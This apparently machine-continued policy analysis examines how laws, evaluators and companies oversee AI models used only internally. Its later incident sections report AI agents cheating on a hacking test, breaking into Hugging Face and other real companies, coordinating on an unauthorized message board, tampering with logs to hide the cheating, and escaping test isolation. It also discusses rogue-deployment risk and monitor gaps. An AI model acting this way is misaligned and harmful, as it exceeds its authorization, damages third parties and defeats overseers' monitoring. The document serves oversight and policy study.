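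California's Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports and company summaries through a confidential portal. Its public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the duty to send summaries but doesn't give the number received or describe their contents. The state's yearly public reports, which start in 2027, only have to cover incidents. New York's reports start in 2028 and may include anything else that state's office considers relevant to safety. Outsiders therefore can't tell from official sources whether a company's summary discusses tests of its strongest internal model or only repeats results from a released one.

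One late amendment to California's SB 53 removed internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure and replaced them with confidential summaries, according to a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a draft that required yearly outside audits from 2030. The enacted law requires only that a company describe how it uses outside assessors and, at release, how far they were involved. New York's legislature also dropped outside auditors from its bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

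The duty to report incidents applies whether or not a model is public, but the definition of an incident is narrow. If someone steals an unreleased model's weights, the theft itself counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The provision most likely to apply to an internal model covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception counts even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

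Kwon and Casper note that incident reports give officials information about failures but little about normal operations. Employees can fill some of that gap. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. The late amendments removed contractors from this protection, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent.

### Federal action since June 2026

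The US government has since begun to intervene without a new law. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

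Neither measure does much about a model that a company never intends to release. The 30 days count back from a release date, and such a model has none. Even for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced after 42 days of internal use, 30 days of access would have started 12 days after that use began. An order to stop supplying a model also has less effect if the company doesn't plan to supply it. Withdrawing a public model can even widen the gap between public and internal models while the withdrawal lasts.

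In practice, officials may see more than the order provides for. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the government would not disclose details of the arrangement. It is therefore hard to know whether companies have also let officials examine models with no release date.

Consumer protection law also starts from products, but an investigation under it can extend beyond them. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it needs some connection to what a company sells or tells its customers. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents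 and safeguards. Some of those could concern internal models, in which case scrutiny of products would have spread to unreleased systems. A company that sold nothing to consumers would be a much less likely target.

The draft federal Great American AI Act would instead set a fixed schedule, requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Two members of Congress published it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. The audits wouldn't have to wait for a release, but depending on their scope, they might not cover the strongest internal models. The draft would also bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains. That might block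 parts of the California and New York laws, possibly including their rules on internal use. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks its limits on state law would make it harmful overall as written.

Britain hopes to reach an international agreement called the Manchester Compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Its effect on unreleased models will depend largely on whether those duties begin before release.

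### Proposed standards for internal use

Kwon and Casper suggest basing triggers on what a system does, not on whether a company calls its use research or deployment. Duties could begin when a company relies on the system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Regulators would still depend on the company to report these facts. A trigger based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might cover a harmless system and miss a dangerous one. Regulators could also bar a company from releasing new models until it complies with the rules on internal ones.

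Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in April 2026, propose a common standard for the reports that existing rules leave vague. It would cover any internal model that poses a higher risk than every model the company has released. The higher risk might come from greater capability, fewer safeguards, or a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If such a model invalidated the company's previous argument that internal use is safe, the company would have 14 days to send regulators a new one. A report every three months would cover the combined effect of smaller changes.

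In each report, the company would separately assess the means, motive and opportunity for a model to misbehave on its own and for an employee to misuse one. For the model, evidence about means includes tests of its ability to do AI research or hide its reasoning. Evidence about motive includes tests that give it an apparently unmonitored chance to act against the company, and evidence about opportunity includes its permissions and the monitoring around it. If the 14-day period for Mythos Preview had started on February 24, regulators would have had a report by March 10, four weeks before the public announcement.

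The standard would also have companies compare an internal model's risk with that of public systems, and let them cite recent tests that are still valid instead of repeating them. This would save staff time. But as public models become more dangerous, the same internal model adds less risk by comparison, so a company could find it easier to justify.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, presented a list of disclosures at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. It has four categories:

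- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** what tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the models and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring.
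- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company prohibits, and what it will do if a model behaves badly.

If a company won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would put four items first: how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, what bad behavior the company watches for and how it plans to respond, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The last would be especially useful because someone who knew only a model's test scores couldn't tell whether the model was changing its successor's training without anyone checking.

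They considered putting all this in system cards, which would be convenient for companies, but a card might leave out internal uses unconnected with the model being released. Like Greenblatt, they prefer regular reports, due every 90 days or sooner if use changes significantly. They acknowledge that frequent triggers could lead companies to rush the reports. They would give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders, because publishing figures on computing power might prompt competitors to speed up their internal research. Even then, a company could understate its risks if nobody else can examine the models.

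### Displacement or habit

Kwon and Casper attribute the gaps to product safety law's assumptions that development comes before deployment, that the danger comes from outside use, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. SB 53's opening findings partly reflect these assumptions, describing incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts," although the law's incident rules also cover internal use. But product regulation can start before sale. For example, US drug companies must submit trial plans to the regulator before they test a new drug on people.

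The history of the RAISE Act also suggests that lawmakers tie duties to release more out of habit than because oversight of released models crowds out other scrutiny. An earlier version on the New York State Senate website lists duties that developers must meet "before deploying a frontier model." The final law still requires a report at release, but it also requires developers to register before development and to submit regular summaries on internal use. If work on released models had used up the legislature's capacity, lawmakers would have found it harder to add these duties. This evidence is indirect, since they might have gone further without the release rules.

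The late amendments to SB 53 are the best evidence for displacement. Legislators kept the release report public but made the internal-use assessments confidential, and they may have given up public access to the assessments to save the public report. But that reason isn't in the committee's list. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some definitions of an incident, so legislators were weakening the bill as a whole. Trade secrets and security are also reasons to keep information about internal models confidential.

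The legal texts therefore show a gap in coverage, which habit explains better than crowding out does. The gap has narrowed because the two state laws now require some reporting on internal use. Rules triggered by release could still encourage companies to keep models internal for longer, but that would change what companies release, not how officials divide their attention.

Crowding out is more likely to happen when agencies carry out the laws. A small state office that must review incident reports but has no explicit duty to review summaries may leave the summaries for last. New York reduces this risk by charging large developers for the office's running costs, so the office's budget can grow with its workload. MultiState notes that California's law has no such charge.

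The release report has a public audience and a fixed deadline, while the summary goes to a few officials who can't easily check it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that company staff who prepare both will put more effort into the release report. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of internal reporting to come at the start, after which companies could draw on tests and documents they already produce. If so, the two reports would compete less for staff time later. But Charnock and colleagues didn't study how much time the reports take, and the laws don't require companies to disclose it.

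## Outside assessments of models used inside companies

In 2026, several companies voluntarily showed outsiders much more about their internal models than the California and New York laws require. Most of the published detail comes from METR. Because METR also tests models at release, its work gives some idea of how one evaluator divides its time between released models and stronger internal ones.

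### The Frontier Risk Report

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR set out a new plan to assess each AI company as a whole, at regular intervals, instead of testing one model at a time. It would combine the results into public reports on the industry.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on May 19, describes a pilot covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR use the strongest models they had in-house and read those models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which unpublished facts about it METR could disclose.

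METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

METR examined whatever models the companies had at the time, whether or not they planned to release them. The assessment period happened to include the first weeks of Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview, which began on February 24. METR ran a limited test of an early version of that model in March, so at least one outside group knew something about it before Anthropic announced it on April 7.

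According to METR, a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the use of its unpublished information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymize unpublished facts about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and it acknowledges that this affected the pilot's design and its own judgments during the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main result. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which makes it harder for readers to tell whose internal models most need examining.

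METR stands by its conclusions, and the pilot improved on some earlier arrangements because the companies had no right to approve the public report. But a reader commenting on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a company's periodic argument about the risk from all its models, including those used only internally. Anthropic issued its first on February 24, 2026, and its second on August 14. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second is 186 pages long and raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." The estimate for automated research stayed at "low," but Anthropic was less confident in it because its models scored too high on its best task-based tests for those tests to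 measure further progress.

The August report describes Anthropic's models as of July 15. The strongest was Model 2, an internal model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses its misalignment argument on these two models and covers the others in a short separate section. It also claims that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use than through internal use. Anthropic's risk analysis therefore doesn't appear to neglect its strongest internal model in favor of released ones, although the space a model gets in a report is weak evidence of how long staff spent testing it.

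### What METR's reviews found

METR has reviewed parts of both reports. In the February section on automated research, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of how people used the model. In a review published on May 8, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

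METR wrote that if it relied on the report alone, it would probably disagree with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Public use of the model therefore helped to fill a gap in Anthropic's argument. An internal model can't be checked this way, because outsiders wouldn't expect to hear about its work however capable it was.

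METR reviewed two sections of the August report separately. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight." Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. If limited capability was the main reason for the low risk, it isn't safe to assume that later, stronger models also pose low risk.

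The second review involved much more access. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July 15 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said a factor above two was plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Someone who read only the public version would have been more certain that the factor was below two.

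### How late the assessments arrive

The table shows the number of days from the date each assessment describes to when the assessment was published. In the first two rows, the count starts on the date of Anthropic's own report. For the *Frontier Risk Report* and the research speed-up assessment, it starts on the last day of METR's assessment period.

| METR's assessment | Describes models as of | Published | Delay in days |
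|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | February 11 | March 12 | 29 |
| Review of the February risk report's research section | February 24 | May 8 | 73 |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | March 16 | May 19 | 64 |
| Review of the August risk report's misalignment section | July 15 | October 20 | 97 |
| Review of the August risk report's research section | July 15 | November 5 | 113 |
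| Research speed-up assessment | October 29 | November 5 | 7 |

The review METR published on May 8 was already out of date. It covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic's staff had started using the stronger Mythos Preview on the day of the February report, and the company had announced the model 31 days before the review.

METR estimates that Anthropic's internal models have recently gained about 29 points a year on its capability index. At that pace, Anthropic's best model would have improved by about 8 points during the August report's 97-day delay and 9 points during its 113-day delay. Internal models are on average about 5 points ahead of public ones, so when the reviews appeared, Anthropic's newest internal model was probably further ahead of the reviewed models than it usually is ahead of the public ones. That much progress would also have used up Greenblatt's six-month safety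 margin.

METR isn't responsible for all of the delay, since Anthropic took 30 days to publish the August report. The reviews appeared 67 and 83 days after publication. The March review was much faster. It covered a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had shared in unredacted form (METR, 2026).

A late review can still improve the next report. METR expected Anthropic to update the public versions of both early documents, and a flaw in a survey is worth fixing even after the company has moved on to another model. But a review that comes out three months after a company decides to start using a model internally can't inform that decision.

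The speed-up assessment appeared much sooner, a week after METR finished work at Anthropic. METR staff had been studying the company's data while its research was under way, instead of waiting for a finished report. But some of that data was months old by then, making it older than the one-week gap suggests.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

In its largest published study of a single company, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the study for 11 weeks. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

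METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. Its estimate of 1.9 times, from Anthropic's capability index, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

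In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the data points from internal models rule out that argument. He says they raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9. The difference is small compared with METR's margin of error, but it suggests that outsiders who can study only released models may be slow to notice a change in the pace of progress.

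METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It notes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so other experts might have read it differently.

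Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI are redacted. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. The redaction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress," which Cotra says requires both a doubling in the pace of progress and a plausible case that AI is the cause. Outsiders can examine some of the evidence for the doubling, but they have to trust METR and Anthropic on much of the case that AI caused it. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" it.

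A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the full text. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain it too, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is reasonable, since publishing its methods could speed up the research that METR is worried about. But this concern is a weaker reason to withhold the methods from legislators who could read the report in confidence.

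### Employee-like access

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access." The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six-person METR team company equipment and office space. Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives more of the terms. The team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer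 data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

These terms are better for METR than the terms of the two assessments it published in the following weeks. Anthropic could have vetoed the October 20 review, and it could redact any unpublished information from the speed-up assessment. METR had begun both assessments before the announcement, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected future terms to be different.

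Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. SE Gyges (2026) had already rejected that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first made the commitment. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

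The ban on vetoes answers part of this criticism because Anthropic can no longer suppress an unwelcome report, but it doesn't give METR a legal right to stay. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes donations and refuses payment for its work, so it doesn't depend on the company for money. METR does accept free use of companies' models, and the *Frontier Risk Report* shows that dependence on access can also influence an evaluator's judgment.

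Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find problems itself. In August, while gathering records of its models' activity to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its earlier search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these records showed a fourth case in which one of its models had gained unauthorized access to a real outside system. The model in this case was an early version of Opus 4.6.

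### Evaluators' staff and choices

The speed-up assessment gives a rough idea of how much work it takes to examine a company's internal research. Two and a half people spent 11 weeks on it, about half a year of work for one person, and it covered a single question at a single company. Repeating it every three months at all four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* would take eight or nine full-time staff, unless later rounds took less work. An evaluator would need still more people to study alignment and safeguards at the same depth.

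METR's capacity is growing. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes hiring researchers, converting some contractors to full-time staff, and adding operations and policy staff. But it still works under constraints. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says outside investigations can't share all their evidence because of limited capacity and companies' need to protect trade secrets. Companies also have to contribute staff time, and METR thanks employees at all four companies for putting "substantial effort" into the pilot.

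The Progress Report also calls periodic assessments of a company "much more promising" for risks from misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. METR's proposals in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* start from three questions about a company's internal AI rather than from a list of models. The first is what internal incidents reveal about alignment, and whether training may be hiding worse problems. The second is whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and the third is how much AI is speeding up research.

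METR's published work has shifted in the same direction. METR lists nine evaluations of particular models or groups of models for 2025 but only two for 2026, or three counting its unlisted June test of Mythos 5. In 2026 it also produced the *Frontier Risk Report*, the speed-up assessment and four reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk. If the same staff did both kinds of work, internal assessments may have displaced some tests of released models, which is the reverse of the crowding-out claim. The earlier tests may also have used time that METR could have spent on internal models, if companies had given it access.

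This is weak evidence, because a count of reports doesn't measure hours of work. METR may also have moved some tests into broader publications. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, uses tests of public models to assess capabilities relevant to AI research. Two of its 11 contributors, Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes, also wrote the October 20 review of Anthropic's July models, so some METR staff do both kinds of work. Either kind could leave them less time for the other, but they can also apply what they learn from one to the other.

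METR's work offers clearer evidence of such spillover. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used its evaluations of public models, companies' system cards and other public research alongside the private information. It later used the report's findings on trends and earlier models when it tested Mythos 5 before release. Hawk, its open-source software for running large evaluations, could also be used on either kind of model, and at least one government unit uses it.

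The Mythos 5 test also shows that staff time isn't the only constraint. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set meant to quickly establish the most it could do. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and completed some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could. The tasks were therefore too easy to show the limits of its abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. Harder tasks written for released models would also help in testing internal ones, and vice versa.

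METR has little choice about what to test at companies that don't cooperate with it. The three evaluations it lists as having no company involvement are all of Chinese models, either DeepSeek's or Alibaba's Qwen, and METR says it does such work after release. xAI has given METR access to and free use of its models for other work, but it wasn't among the four companies named in the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR would learn nothing more about these developers' unreleased models by testing fewer of their public ones.

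## Incidents of 2026 involving unreleased and released models

In May 2026, METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report* that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. In July, agents at OpenAI did something close to that and attacked another company in the process. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into real companies during tests. In both cases, the models ran without safeguards that protect the public versions. The companies' explanations for this give some evidence on whether protecting released products reduces scrutiny of internal models.

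### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been running them through an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and they had searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers.

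OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model that OpenAI offers to customers, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

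Chris Painter, METR's president, later told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents for the test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

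The test contributed to this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. Testing a strong model can therefore cause the kind of harm the test is supposed to measure, and testing a weak model is much less likely to do so.

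OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop customers from using its models for high-risk hacking, without ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, and without the automatic reviewer that checks a model's actions. The monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehavior were also off. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's instructions and software can make attacks on infrastructure during this test more than 100 times rarer. It also estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may overstate what was possible in July, because OpenAI had since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

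### Three companies breached by Claude models

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic started searching its records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organization, so Anthropic counts three incidents, each with a different model.

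| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognized this in all four runs but continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials taken from a security company | Considered the possibility, then reasoned that it was in a simulation |
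| Internal research test model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The models had been through their normal safety training, but Anthropic ran them without the filters and monitoring it uses on public versions. Anthropic wrote that those safeguards would have blocked what the models did.

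The internal model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop on its own. SC Media reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but they show that an unreleased model isn't necessarily the worst behaved.

These breaches were also rare, occurring in about one run in 23,500. Someone who read a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed them. Even in its large search, Anthropic missed a case involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It found that case in August while collecting records for METR.

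### OpenAI's second pause

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, announced stronger isolation for tests and much wider monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. For Astra, still unreleased at the time, the requirement covered all tool use.

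Despite these measures, on September 20 an agent being tested on information search reached the internet without permission and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. The company said the incident had exposed a gap in its controls, and that it would resume training only after fixing the gap and testing the system further.

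This time the monitors were on and flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. The harm was far smaller than in July, but extending monitoring to internal tests isn't enough if nothing stops the model after an alarm.

### Why the safeguards were missing

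One explanation is that companies build protections for the products they release but don't extend them to their own use. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, suggested something similar at a briefing in Washington on September 29. According to Gioino, Chan said that running models with "cyber safeguards off" and doing too little red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents." He didn't name specific incidents. He also suggested that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent the settings in which they have used the model.

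The other explanation is that companies switch safeguards off on purpose, to measure what a model can do. In its first statement, OpenAI said the safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" because the test measured hacking ability. Anthropic gave the same reason. Bowen and colleagues had recommended testing models this way.

The need to measure an agent's abilities can justify turning off filters, but it is a poor reason to turn off monitoring. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't lower the agent's score, unless the alert ends the run or the agent behaves differently because it is being watched. OpenAI now requires monitoring in these tests, so it evidently considers monitoring compatible with measurement. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring of test logs among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

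The first explanation, then, fits monitoring better. OpenAI wrote that it "did not extend" the safeguards on its public models to all internal tests. But before July it was already monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. It said it had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier training because it considered them the riskiest. OpenAI therefore gave monitoring of its hacking tests a lower priority than monitoring of other internal work, as well as of ChatGPT.

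The mix of models supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 all have public versions with safeguards, but all three ran without them in these tests. Their level of protection depended on the setting, not on whether they had been released.

OpenAI had also been examining internal use before the attack came to light. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Internal use thus led to tests that OpenAI can run on later models, including ones it releases.

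Even where the first explanation holds, it shows only a gap in monitoring, not that oversight of weaker deployed models crowded out scrutiny of stronger ones. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, but it hasn't said that it left the tests unmonitored to save computing power for its products.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, with "significant cost and delays to frontier research." The extra scrutiny seems to have drawn resources mainly from building stronger models rather than from checking weaker ones. But OpenAI didn't say which teams the staff came from, and some may have been working on released products.

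The dates are consistent with some crowding out. An internal team saw signs of the message board and of unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 Sol for release in the same period. METR's *Updates* lists a summary of its pre-release evaluation of that model on June 26. The launch may have kept people from following up the warnings, as Greenblatt's argument about release pressure would predict. OpenAI attributes the lapse to weak procedures for escalating concerns. To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need to know who saw the warnings and what else they were working on that month.

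### Harm done with weaker systems

People can also do harm with weaker, publicly available models. For example, attackers could combine automated tools with cheap open models.

An attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, shows how AI can help an attacker who uses ordinary methods. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, told the Senate subcommittee that an AI system directed the attacker toward the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. According to Liu, the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" rather than inventing new ways to attack industrial systems.

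Defenders can study the models attackers use to learn which old weaknesses have become easy to exploit, and so what to fix first. Examining OpenAI's strongest internal model would be a poor substitute, because it would show what attackers might do later. It would still be useful as an early warning, since OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. But a utility with few security staff more urgently needs to know what today's attackers can do.

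Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI companions, faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The lawsuits don't by themselves establish that the chatbot caused a death. But the alleged harm has little to do with capability and depends on who uses the system, for how long and in what state of mind. A company can't learn this by measuring how well a stronger model writes code or breaks into computers, or by observing a model that only its engineers use, because lonely teenagers aren't using it.

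The families and lawyers scrutinizing Character.AI couldn't easily have turned to an internal model instead, because they have a claim only against the company whose product the child used. But a government cyber agency could move some of its experts from tracking attacks that use open models to testing frontier models.

### How attention moved after July

Politicians responded to the Hugging Face attack within days. Reuters (2026) reported on July 23 that lawmakers had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act," which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members, from both parties, also proposed that auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce conduct independent security audits of the developers of the most powerful models. Senator Maria Cantwell cited an event of the previous week in calling for federal agencies to lead the testing of frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee,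 *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information, which ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described as a sign of growing concern in Washington.

Painter testified at a September 30 hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks." The hearing's central example was the attack by OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring during training, testing and deployment. Both recommendations would cover a model that never reaches customers.

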